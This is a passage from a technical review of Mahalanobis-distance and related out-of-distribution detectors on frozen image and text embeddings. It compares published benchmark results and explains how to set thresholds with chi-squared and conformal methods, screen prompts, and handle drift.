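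One could also train a classifier to separate the background corpus from the ID texts. A logistic regression on the same embeddings reached 0.997 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, well above the background-corrected distance's 0.828. But the classifier gave near- and far-OOD texts similar scores, while the distance placed other news between the ID articles and the dialogues. That ordering is useful for a system that should summarise unfamiliar news but refuse a chat transcript.

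Ren and colleagues also scored the summaries the model wrote, and the plain Mahalanobis AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail rose to 0.944. Hofmann and colleagues got only 0.627 on the same kind of test. The results might differ because Ren and colleagues fitted the Gaussian to summaries written by people, while Hofmann and colleagues appear to have used generated ones.

Both models had already been trained on their task when the detector was applied. It is still unknown how much a background corpus would help on a frozen general-purpose encoder such as Qwen3.

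### Text-embedding models and prompted models

Text-embedding models are language models trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar et al., 2026) used three of them, Qwen3-Embedding, BGE-M3 and E5, to detect harmful prompts. In one comparison, with 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones, the AUROC was 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 for Euclidean distance from the mean.

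They also report that the Euclidean distances of safe texts closely follow the distribution expected for a Gaussian with equal variance in all 1,024 directions. With equal variances, Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance would rank texts identically, so the large gap between their AUROCs is evidence that the variances are unequal. The comparison also has the same weakness as the SST test, because the safe texts are instructions written for an assistant, and toxic texts from another source may differ from them in form as well as harmfulness.

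Larger language models can also judge a query directly. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) reports that a prompted Claude model caught 85.6% of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries with an F1 score of 85.0%, which implies that about 84% of its rejections were correct. A fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier caught 58.1%. The global score on the largest Qwen3 would catch only about 38% at the same precision and the usual mix of test queries, assuming that the scores of in-scope and out-of-scope queries follow bell curves of equal width. Prompting needs a list of the supported intents and a call to a large model for every query, while the global score needs only example queries and an embedding that the system may already have computed.

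## Comparison with detectors that look at local structure

A single Gaussian can't represent an empty region between two groups of ID embeddings. Other detectors can account for such gaps using the same unlabelled embeddings, either by comparing the new input with nearby embeddings or by fitting a more flexible model.

### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, store the ID embeddings, scaled to unit length, and measure how far a new embedding $z$ is from the $k$-th nearest of them, $z_{(k)}$:

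$$r_k(z) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|$$

An input with a large distance is probably OOD. The score is a rough estimate of density, because a ball of radius $r_k$ around $z$ contains $k$ of the $N$ ID embeddings, and a smaller ball means that they are denser there. The best $k$ grows with the dataset. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

The detector needs no covariance or labels, but it has to store the ID embeddings and search them for every input. With 50,000 embeddings of length 768, an exhaustive search takes about 38 million multiplications, 130 times as many as the global score but still far fewer than the encoder. For ImageNet and a ResNet-50, the stored embeddings take about 10 gigabytes. Keeping a random 1% of them and lowering $k$ to 10 is usually enough. On a ResNet-50 with standard training, this changed the average FPR95 only from 54.7% to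 54.3% and cut the total time per image from 10.3 to 7.0 milliseconds.

Scaling embeddings to unit length matters more here than for most Mahalanobis detectors. Without it, FPR95 on ImageNet rose by 61 percentage points, because ID embeddings were longer than OOD ones and therefore farther from each other.

### What nearest neighbours catch and what they miss

Take the earlier example in which the global score accepts a new class halfway between two known ones, whose means lie at −5 and 5 on the first axis. Nearest neighbours avoid this mistake because few ID embeddings lie near the midpoint, but how clearly the new class stands out depends on the other 767 directions. The table gives the average squared distance from an input to the members of the nearest known class, without unit-length scaling:

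| Variance in each of the other 767 directions | ID inputs | New class | Standard deviation among ID inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17.3 | 34.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1,536 | 1,553 | 39 |

The new class is 17 units farther away in both cases. That is more than 11 standard deviations when the other directions vary little, but less than half a standard deviation when they vary as much as the first axis does within a class. The $k$-th neighbour is closer than the average class member, but the pattern is the same. The smaller variances can't improve the global score, because rescaling the coordinates leaves it unchanged.

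Nearest neighbours therefore work best when OOD inputs differ from ID inputs in high-variance directions, which dominate Euclidean distance, and do badly when the difference is mainly in low-variance ones. In the earlier example with 20 directions of variance 1 and 748 of variance 0.001, OOD inputs had 1.3 times the ID variance in the 748 low-variance directions. Their average global score was 5.7 standard deviations above the ID average. Their average squared Euclidean distance to the ID embeddings was only 0.22 higher than that of ID inputs, while the standard deviation among ID inputs was 6.3, so nearest neighbours would do little better than guessing.

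Real embeddings can have the same problem. *SSD* measured AUROC along each eigenvector separately, with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, and the directions with the most variance separated the two datasets worst. Whitening the embeddings before the search would give low-variance directions as much weight as the others, but random variation in hundreds of directions could then hide a gap between clusters, as in the second row of the table.

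Sun and colleagues compared nearest neighbours with the class-conditional Mahalanobis score on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The FPR95s are:

| OOD data | Class-conditional Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 83.5% | 47.8% |
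| Average | 37.9% | 29.2% |

Nearest neighbours have the better average, but Mahalanobis distance wins on three of the five sets, two of them by a wide margin.

### Several clusters

A compromise is to divide the ID embeddings into clusters with k-means and fit a Gaussian to each. SSD then uses the distance to the nearest cluster, where cluster $m$ has mean $\mu_m$ and its own covariance $\Sigma_m$:

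$$\min_m\, (z-\mu_m)^\top \Sigma_m^{-1}(z-\mu_m)$$

With two clusters, the midpoint between them is no longer the most typical point under this score. The score still weights each direction by its inverse variance, so in 768 dimensions the new class would barely stand out.

Scoring time grows in proportion to the number of clusters, but a shortage of data is usually the greater problem. Dividing 50,000 embeddings into 10 equal clusters leaves 5,000 for estimating each covariance. When $d = 768$, sampling error reduces the separation of a shifted OOD group to about 92% of its ideal size with 10 clusters, and to 48% with 50. Broad clusters are also more likely to give the minimum distance, because a larger covariance makes every distance to the cluster smaller. A full Gaussian mixture corrects for this by including $\log\det\Sigma_m$ in its density.

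A single cluster worked well for SSD's label-free networks, but more clusters helped with supervised classifiers. This makes sense if training with labels pulls the classes apart. One cluster is therefore a reasonable starting point for a frozen encoder that never learned the ID classes.

### What an autoencoder fails to reconstruct

In MaRS, the residual-based detector from Di Salvo and colleagues, the autoencoder compresses each embedding to 128 numbers and reconstructs it as $\hat z$. The score is the Mahalanobis length of the residual $r = z - \hat z$:

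$$S_{\text{MaRS}}(z) = r^\top \Sigma_r^{-1} r$$

where $\Sigma_r$ is the covariance of the ID residuals. For $d = 768$, the autoencoder adds about 690,000 multiplications per input, roughly twice the cost of the distance itself.

If the autoencoder were linear and trained to minimise squared error, it would reproduce the 128 leading directions exactly and discard the rest. MaRS would then be the sum of $y_i^2/\lambda_i$ over the remaining directions, much like the trailing-direction detector that worked well on product defects. The actual autoencoder is nonlinear, so it can also follow curved structure that no single ellipsoid fits. But MaRS doesn't reliably detect a new class at the midpoint between the clusters. The autoencoder may reconstruct points there just as accurately as points inside the clusters, in which case the residual doesn't reveal the gap.

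Di Salvo and colleagues tested MaRS on a small supervised ViT. The average covers all five tests, including an easy far-OOD one that the table omits:

| Detector | Tumour cells, new scanners | Tumour cells, near-OOD | Children's chest X-rays | Skin lesions | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.909 | 0.801 | 0.906 | 0.574 | 0.838 |
| Linear residual, Euclidean length | 0.921 | 0.829 | 0.929 | 0.573 | 0.850 |
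| Autoencoder residual, Euclidean length | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.927 | 0.509 | 0.816 |
| Mahalanobis++, with class labels | 0.926 | 0.838 | 0.931 | 0.572 | 0.853 |
| MaRS | 0.934 | 0.834 | 0.940 | 0.592 | 0.860 |

MaRS beats nearest neighbours in every column, but its average lead over the linear residual is only 0.010. The comparison includes neither the global score nor a Mahalanobis distance on the linear residual, so it is unclear whether the autoencoder adds anything beyond a covariance alone. MaRS works better on embeddings taken before the encoder's final layer normalisation, while Mahalanobis++ and the linear residual work better on those taken after it.

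### ReSCOPED, step by step

Barkley and colleagues compare the global score with ReSCOPED, their detector based on a diffusion model. It works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the ID embeddings and train a small network to remove it. The network has about eight million weights and takes two minutes to train on one GPU.
2. Use the network to estimate $s(z)$, the gradient of the log-density of slightly noisy ID embeddings. This vector points towards places where embeddings are more common, and it is long where the density changes steeply. (The diffusion literature calls it the "score".)
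3. Estimate the curvature $\kappa(z) = -\mathrm{tr}(\nabla s(z))$, which measures how the gradient changes around $z$. A random direction gives an estimate without computing all $d$ derivatives.
4. Compute the ratio $T(z) = \|s(z)\|^2/\kappa(z)$.
5. Estimate the density of $T$ on the ID embeddings by placing a small bell curve at each value and averaging them. The final score is minus the logarithm of this density at the new input's $T$.

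The ratio is useful because $\|s\|^2$ and $\kappa$ have the same average over the distribution they describe, so $T$ is often close to 1 for ID inputs. Values far above or below the usual range count as suspicious, whereas the Mahalanobis test is one-sided.

If the embeddings were Gaussian and the noise negligible, the gradient would be $-\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$ and the curvature $\sum_i 1/\lambda_i$. The ratio would then be

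$$T(z) = \frac{\sum_i y_i^2/\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\lambda_i}$$

This ratio is an average of the Mahalanobis terms $y_i^2/\lambda_i$, weighted by $1/\lambda_i$, so it relies even more on low-variance directions than the Mahalanobis score does. In the two-dimensional example with variances 4 and 0.04, the points (4, 0) and (0, 1) have Mahalanobis scores of 4 and 25, but ratios of 0.04 and 24.8. The added noise acts like a ridge equal to the noise variance. Barkley and colleagues use noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1, equivalent to a ridge of about 0.01 on their normalised embeddings.

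On clustered data, ReSCOPED can use information that the global score lacks. Halfway between two clusters in one dimension, the pulls towards them cancel, so the gradient is zero. The density is at a minimum there, which makes the curvature negative (−24 in the example with means at −5 and 5). The ratio is therefore 0, well below its usual value. But looking at local structure doesn't remove the dilution problem. With 767 other directions of variance 1, $T$ would be about 1.03 at the midpoint, which is well within the normal range because its standard deviation among ID inputs is about 0.05.

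ReSCOPED needs one pass through the small network and one derivative computation per input. For the largest Qwen3 embeddings, this takes 5.4 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

### ReSCOPED against the global score

Each cell gives the AUROC of the global score, then that of ReSCOPED. The ImageNet-200 row averages the two near-OOD sets.

| Test | DINOv3-S | DINOv3-B | DINOv3-L |
|---|---|---|---|
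| ImageNet-200 | 0.707 / 0.614 | 0.797 / 0.834 | 0.887 / 0.882 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.864 / 0.864 | 0.923 / 0.919 | 0.970 / 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.997 / 0.994 | 0.990 / 0.968 | 0.983 / 0.969 |

| Test | BERT | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.791 / 0.815 | 0.856 / 0.856 | 0.867 / 0.861 | 0.903 / 0.900 |
| SST | 0.965 / 0.802 | 0.939 / 0.764 | 0.934 / 0.876 | 0.951 / 0.949 |

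Which detector is better depends on the dataset with BERT, but the two differ by at most 0.003 with the largest Qwen3. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the gap between detectors shrinks as encoders improve and becomes negligible on strong ones.

Two of the five tests support this clearly. On SST, the gap shrinks from 0.175 to 0.058 to 0.002 across the Qwen3 models, almost entirely because ReSCOPED improves. On ImageNet-200, it shrinks from 0.093 to 0.037 to 0.005, but the better-scoring method changes twice. With only three sizes, the near-tie on the large model could be a point where the two methods' scores cross rather than lasting convergence.

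The other tests offer little support. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and on CLINC150, the two detectors were already level on the smallest DINOv3 and Qwen3 models, so there was no gap to close. Against SVHN, the gap is larger on the large DINOv3 than on the small one, and ReSCOPED orders 3.1% of pairs wrongly, compared with 1.7% for the global score. Both detectors are nearly perfect on the remaining small-image dataset pairs.

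On Gaussian data, ReSCOPED and Mahalanobis distance are both weighted sums of the same terms, so they differ less than the labels "local" and "global" suggest. Agreement between them is weak evidence about detectors that weight directions differently, such as nearest neighbours.

### Nearest neighbours on strong encoders

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) compared nearest neighbours with Mahalanobis++ on 42 frozen image encoders in *Representation Trajectories Matters*. Each table cell gives the AUROC of nearest neighbours, then that of Mahalanobis++, both averaged across near- and far-OOD sets. The smallest ConvNeXt is the "tiny" version, and the EfficientNetV2 sizes are small, medium and large.

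| Encoder | ID data | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ImageNet | 0.869 / 0.916 | 0.878 / 0.927 | 0.897 / 0.941 |
| DeiT3 | ImageNet | 0.814 / 0.865 | 0.825 / 0.877 | 0.840 / 0.888 |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 0.830 / 0.889 | 0.857 / 0.890 | 0.862 / 0.890 |
| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.874 / 0.869 | 0.894 / 0.876 | 0.910 / 0.893 |
| ViT | CIFAR-100 | 0.890 / 0.910 | 0.940 / 0.962 | 0.955 / 0.963 |
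| DeiT3 | CIFAR-100 | 0.835 / 0.837 | 0.819 / 0.852 | 0.781 / 0.853 |

The gap doesn't shrink consistently with encoder size. It narrows for ConvNeXt, stays between 0.044 and 0.049 for the ViTs on ImageNet, and grows from 0.002 to 0.072 for DeiT3 on CIFAR-100, where nearest neighbours get worse as the encoder grows. On EfficientNetV2, nearest neighbours are better at every size. A gap of 0.044 can also mean a large difference in false positives. For the largest ViT on ImageNet, FPR95 is 45.4% with nearest neighbours and 23.8% with Mahalanobis++.

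The gap between nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis++ is smaller but still visible on the encoders closest to those in Barkley and colleagues' study. With ImageNet as ID, the two methods have AUROCs of 0.895 and 0.913 on base-size DINOv2, and 0.829 and 0.856 on base-size DINOv3. De la Jara and colleagues didn't test the large DINOv3, where the global score and ReSCOPED converge.

These results don't refute the claim about label-free detectors, because Mahalanobis++ needs labels to compute its class means, while nearest neighbours use none. Some of the gap may come from the labels, so the label-free global score could perform closer to nearest neighbours or even worse than them. De la Jara and colleagues also fitted the ImageNet detectors to only 50 images per class, but that probably isn't why nearest neighbours did worse, since Sun and colleagues lost almost no performance with about 13 per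 class.

Nearest neighbours can work on a strong encoder. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.922 for them on the base-size DINOv2, with ImageNet as ID. FPR95 varies widely across the four OOD sets; it is 5.7% on iNaturalist (nature photographs) and 43.3% on Places (scenes).

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the choice of encoder usually matters more than the choice between these detectors. In De la Jara and colleagues' ImageNet tests, Mahalanobis++ scores from 0.618 on a ViT trained to fill in hidden parts of images to 0.941 on the largest supervised ViT, while the two detectors differ by less than 0.06 on most encoders. The choice of detector still matters with good encoders. In the comparison of ImageNet models in *Mahalanobis++*, the unit-length class-conditional score was the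 best method on four of the five strongest models.

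## Setting a threshold and using the score in practice

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still flag nearly every input or almost none at a threshold chosen beforehand. For example, adding 500 to the score of every new input leaves AUROC unchanged but makes that threshold useless.

Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, ran into this problem with a frozen network that detects coughs in sound recordings. They rejected a detection if its embedding was too far from those of correctly detected coughs. On new recordings, the distance separated real coughs from false detections with an AUROC of 0.86. But when they tuned a threshold on one half of the data and applied it to the other half, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 82% to 34%. They had also used the first half to estimate the mean and covariance,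 which is a likely cause of the drop because data used for fitting get smaller distances than new data.

### The chi-squared threshold

Let $\alpha$ be the false-alarm rate, the share of ID inputs that the operator is willing to flag. If the embeddings are Gaussian and the mean and covariance are exact, the score $S$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. Write $F_d(t)$ for the probability that such a score is at most $t$. A threshold of $t$ then flags a share $1 - F_d(t)$ of ID inputs. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $t$ gives

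$$t = F_d^{-1}(1-\alpha)$$

For $d = 768$, the threshold is 834 at a false-alarm rate of 5%, 862 at 1% and 895 at 0.1%. These values are so close together that a small error in the scores can change the false-alarm rate a lot. If real ID scores were 10% higher than the theory predicts, the 1% threshold would flag 34% of ID inputs. Sampling error alone inflates the scores of new inputs by 8% when the detector is fitted on 10,000 embeddings.

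This is the threshold with which Rippel and colleagues flagged 99.8% of intact products. They had set it at three sigma, which should flag 0.3%, and used EfficientNet-B0, a smaller version of their B4 classifier. Adding altered copies of the photographs to the fitting set helped but didn't solve the problem on either version:

| Target false-alarm rate | B0, intact flagged | B0, defects caught | B4, intact flagged | B4, defects caught |
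|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.7% | 30.4% | 89.1% | 66.1% | 98.4% |
| 4.6% | 19.3% | 84.2% | 56.0% | 97.3% |
| 0.3% | 13.5% | 80.2% | 44.7% | 95.9% |
| 0.00006% | 6.5% | 72.7% | 28.2% | 91.6% |

B4 ranks the products better, with an AUROC of 0.971 against 0.932 for B0, but its false-alarm rate is much further from the target. B0 meets the loosest target but misses the strict ones badly, as expected if the real scores have heavier tails than the chi-squared distribution. However, these figures are averages over 15 kinds of product, so the same pattern could appear if the threshold failed completely on a few of them.

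Keeping only the leading directions that together hold 99% of the variance reduced B0's false alarm rate to 5.8%, against a target of 0.3%, but the detector then caught only 66.1% of defects. The formula also stops applying when the detector adds a ridge or sums scores over several layers.

### Quantiles of held-out scores

It is better to measure the distribution of scores than to assume it. The operator splits the in-distribution data in two, fits the Gaussian on one part, scores the other, and sets the threshold at a high quantile of those scores. This threshold accounts for sampling error, heavy tails and the ridge, since all three affect the held-out scores.

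According to *MahaVar*, the threshold is typically set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID validation inputs. Roschewitz and Glocker set their nearest-neighbour threshold at the 99th percentile. The encoder, layer and ridge should be chosen before the threshold is set, because tuning them on the held-out scores would make those scores unrepresentative of scores on new inputs.

### Conformal p-values

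Conformal p-values turn the quantile into a test with an exact guarantee. Suppose there are $n$ held-out ID inputs with scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$. The p-value of a new input $z$ is

$$p(z) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S(z)\}}{n+1}$$

where $\#$ counts the held-out inputs that score at least as high as the new one. The detector flags the input if $p(z) \le \alpha$. A new ID input then has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of raising a false alarm, whatever the distribution of the embeddings.

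The guarantee requires the held-out inputs and the new ID input to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. The new input's score is then equally likely to hold any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so the chance that it is among the top $k$ is $k/(n+1)$. *ConfHit* (2026) also specifies that the scoring procedure must not have used the held-out data.

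With 1,000 held-out inputs and $\alpha = 1\%$, the detector flags an input if at most nine held-out inputs score at least as high, because $(1+9)/1001$ is just below 0.01 and $(1+10)/1001$ is above it. The threshold is therefore the tenth-highest held-out score, and the probability of a false alarm is 10/1001, or 0.999%.

This probability is an average over all the held-out sets the operator could have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that an unlucky set can produce far more false alarms, and that more data won't correct this once the threshold is fixed. With 1,000 held-out inputs and a 1% target, the long-run false-alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 991) distribution. It lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of held-out sets and exceeds 1.5% for about 7%. With 10,000 held-out inputs, the 95% range narrows to 0.8–1.2%.

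An operator who needs more certainty about the false-alarm rate can raise the threshold. Using the sixth-highest of the 1,000 scores instead of the tenth-highest gives about 93% confidence that the long-run rate stays below 1%, but it catches fewer OOD inputs. Bates and colleagues also derive a correction that holds for every threshold at once. With 1,000 held-out inputs and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

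The false-alarm guarantee doesn't ensure that the detector catches OOD inputs, since a score that was pure noise would also satisfy it. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) makes this point about three detectors, each with its own 5% threshold, and adds that the guarantee doesn't cover all three jointly. If an input has to pass all three, the false-alarm rate could reach 15%. The same applies when a user combines the global score with a relative score or with scores from other layers. Setting each of three thresholds at 1.67% would keep the total below about 5%.

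### When OOD inputs are rare

Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD and the detector flags 1% of ID inputs. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 OOD ones, and the detector raises 999 false alarms. Even if it catches all 100, only 9.1% of its alarms are true. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD and the detector catches a share $r$ of them, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

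A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers $r$. If ID and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC determines the trade-off. The first two rows below use the AUROC of the global score on the largest Qwen3 model and CLINC150:

| AUROC | False-alarm rate | OOD inputs caught | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.903 | 1% | 31% | 3% |
| 0.903 | 0.1% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 83% | 8% |
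| 0.99 | 0.1% | 58% | 37% |

At the stricter setting, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 may be practical if a person can review each alarm in a few seconds. A detector with an AUROC of 0.903 would miss about nine in ten OOD inputs, and nine in ten of its alarms would still be false.

An operator who scores inputs in batches can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the share of alarms that are false, with a target of $\alpha$. The procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of $m$ inputs, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, the procedure keeps the expected share below $\alpha$, again on average over held-out sets. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) develops bounds on the share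 itself.

This procedure needs a large held-out set when OOD inputs are rare. With 1,000 held-out inputs, no p-value can be below 1/1001. To flag anything in a batch of 100,000 at a target of 10%, the procedure would need about 1,000 inputs that score higher than every held-out one. If the batch contained 100 OOD inputs and all of them scored that high, about 100 in-distribution inputs would too. That is only about 200 in total, so the procedure would normally flag nothing.

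### Screening prompts before generation

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first word of its answer. This step, called prefill, already produces hidden states for every prompt token. A detector can average them, score the average, and send an unusual request to a person or another system before the model starts generating an answer.

Barkley and colleagues timed this kind of screening with ReSCOPED, their diffusion-based detector, which added 5.4 milliseconds on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. They illustrated it with two CLINC150 queries and a threshold at the 99th percentile of ID scores. The ID query's score fell below the threshold as more words came in, while the OOD query's score mostly stayed above it. They suggest the global Mahalanobis score as a substitute because it had similar AUROCs on Qwen3, but they don't report timing it. It would probably be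 at least as fast, since it needs less than half as many multiplications per embedding.

Two example queries aren't enough to estimate error rates, and real prompts are more complicated than CLINC150's short questions. Many assistants put the same instructions before every message. If the instructions have 500 tokens and the message has 20, averaging over all 520 makes differences between messages 26 times smaller. Their variances become 676 times smaller, so a fixed ridge is 676 times as large relative to them. Averaging only the message's tokens avoids this. Averages over unfinished messages vary more, so a threshold for complete messages shouldn't be used on them.

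Conformal thresholds also work here, and *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) uses them to limit false alarms for language models specialised in one field. Its score is based on how much of the network one can switch off before the output changes.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A high score means that an input is unusual, not that the model is wrong about it. If a customer reports a stolen card in the style of a formal letter, the detector may flag the message even though the assistant handles it well. The detector would also accept a typical question about transfer fees that the assistant answers with the wrong amount.

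Roschewitz and Glocker estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data by combining distance with the classifier's confidence. They count an input as misclassified if it is too far from the training data, and use confidence for the rest, because errors also occur close to the training data, where classes overlap and distance doesn't help. Combining the two reduced the error of the estimates by a median of 27% compared with the best existing method.

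A harmless change, such as a new location, can also make unusual inputs harder to detect. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, used four frozen image encoders to detect unusual events in surveillance video, such as a bicycle on a footpath. A single Gaussian fitted to normal footage had an average AUROC of 0.704 on the same dataset and 0.497 on footage from other places. The new backgrounds probably changed the embeddings more than the unusual events did. Rashidi also notes that detecting rare events isn't the same as detecting dangerous ones, since a bicycle on a footpath is usually harmless.

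In *TrustMix*, Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) measured the rank correlation between the global Mahalanobis distance and the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. For deeper networks, they averaged the distance over several layers. The correlations were all positive but ranged from 0.08 for the power use of ships and 0.09 for Yelp reviews to 0.39 for ImageNet and 0.49 for photographs of faces. Loss therefore tends to rise with distance, but on some tasks the link is so weak that rejecting distant inputs would hardly reduce the average loss on the rest.

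### Adjusting predictions instead of rejecting inputs

Ziomek and colleagues use the distance $D(x)$ to make a model more cautious without refusing any input. TrustMix combines the model's prediction $p_f$ with a fallback $p_0$:

$$p(y \mid x) = T(x)\,p_f(y \mid x) + (1-T(x))\,p_0(y \mid x)$$

The trust $T(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the distance grows. When the model predicts a number, the default fallback is a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the model's predictions on its training data. Suppose the model predicts 40 with a standard deviation of 2, and the fallback has mean 33 and standard deviation 20. At $T = 0.5$, the combined prediction has mean 36.5 and standard deviation 14.6, so it is far less certain than the model's own prediction.

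A small network learns from labeled, held-out ID inputs how quickly trust should fall as distance grows, so this step needs labels even though the distance itself does not. It works without OOD examples because the model tends to do worse on more unusual ID inputs. Removing the most distant held-out inputs usually reduced performance on OOD data much more than removing the same number at random.

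On corrupted photographs of faces, TrustMix reduced the median loss from 8.36 to 1.57, while a simpler method that widens the prediction in proportion to the same distance reached 2.12. The benefit was smaller on corrupted ImageNet pictures. For a Vision Transformer, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 2.8 to 2.1 percentage points, but the loss rose slightly, from 3.25 to 3.28. The benefit depends heavily on the fallback, which was far better than the model for distant inputs on faces but never better than the model on ImageNet.

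### Drift and refitting

A system's inputs change over time, so they stop being exchangeable with the calibration data. If the bank launches a new kind of card, questions about it are genuine banking messages but may score high because the fitting data contain none. The false-alarm rate can then exceed its target even if the original calibration was correct.

A rise in the daily share of flagged messages is a simple warning sign. If a bank that receives 10,000 messages a day normally has about 100 flagged and suddenly has 300, something has changed. The count alone doesn't show whether customers are asking about a new product or many irrelevant messages are coming in, so a person has to read a sample of the flagged messages.

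If the changed messages are ID, the operator can replace the held-out scores with recent ones, which restores the false-alarm rate but doesn't change the ranking. Refitting the Gaussian can also improve the ranking, but requires a fresh held-out set afterwards. A new encoder version always requires both a refit and new held-out scores, because the old mean and covariance describe the old embeddings. For surveillance cameras, Rashidi's results suggest fitting a separate Gaussian for each location.

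Before the bank refits the detector on new messages, a person should check which flagged messages are genuine. Refitting on every message contaminates the fit with OOD messages, while refitting only on accepted messages means the detector keeps rejecting rare but genuine ones.

OOD inputs in the held-out set also raise the threshold, even when the Gaussian is clean. Suppose the five highest-scoring messages out of 1,000 are OOD. The tenth-highest score is then only the fifth-highest among ID messages, so the false-alarm rate is about 0.5% instead of the intended 1%, and the detector misses more OOD messages. If the 20 highest-scoring messages are OOD, the threshold falls among their scores, and the detector accepts about half of similar messages.

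### Adversarial inputs

Kamoi and Kobayashi tested the global score on images with small changes designed to make a classifier give the wrong answer. On six networks, they combined the scores from several layers using weights learned from examples of each attack. AUROC was between 0.996 and 1 against the fast gradient sign method, which changes all pixels in a single step. It ranged from 0.735 to 0.952 against DeepFool, which searches for a very small change that alters the classifier's answer. With weights learned only from the first attack, AUROC on DeepFool images fell to between 0.698 and 0.902.

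These attacks targeted the classifier and not the detector, and an adversary who adapts to a detector can generally defeat it.
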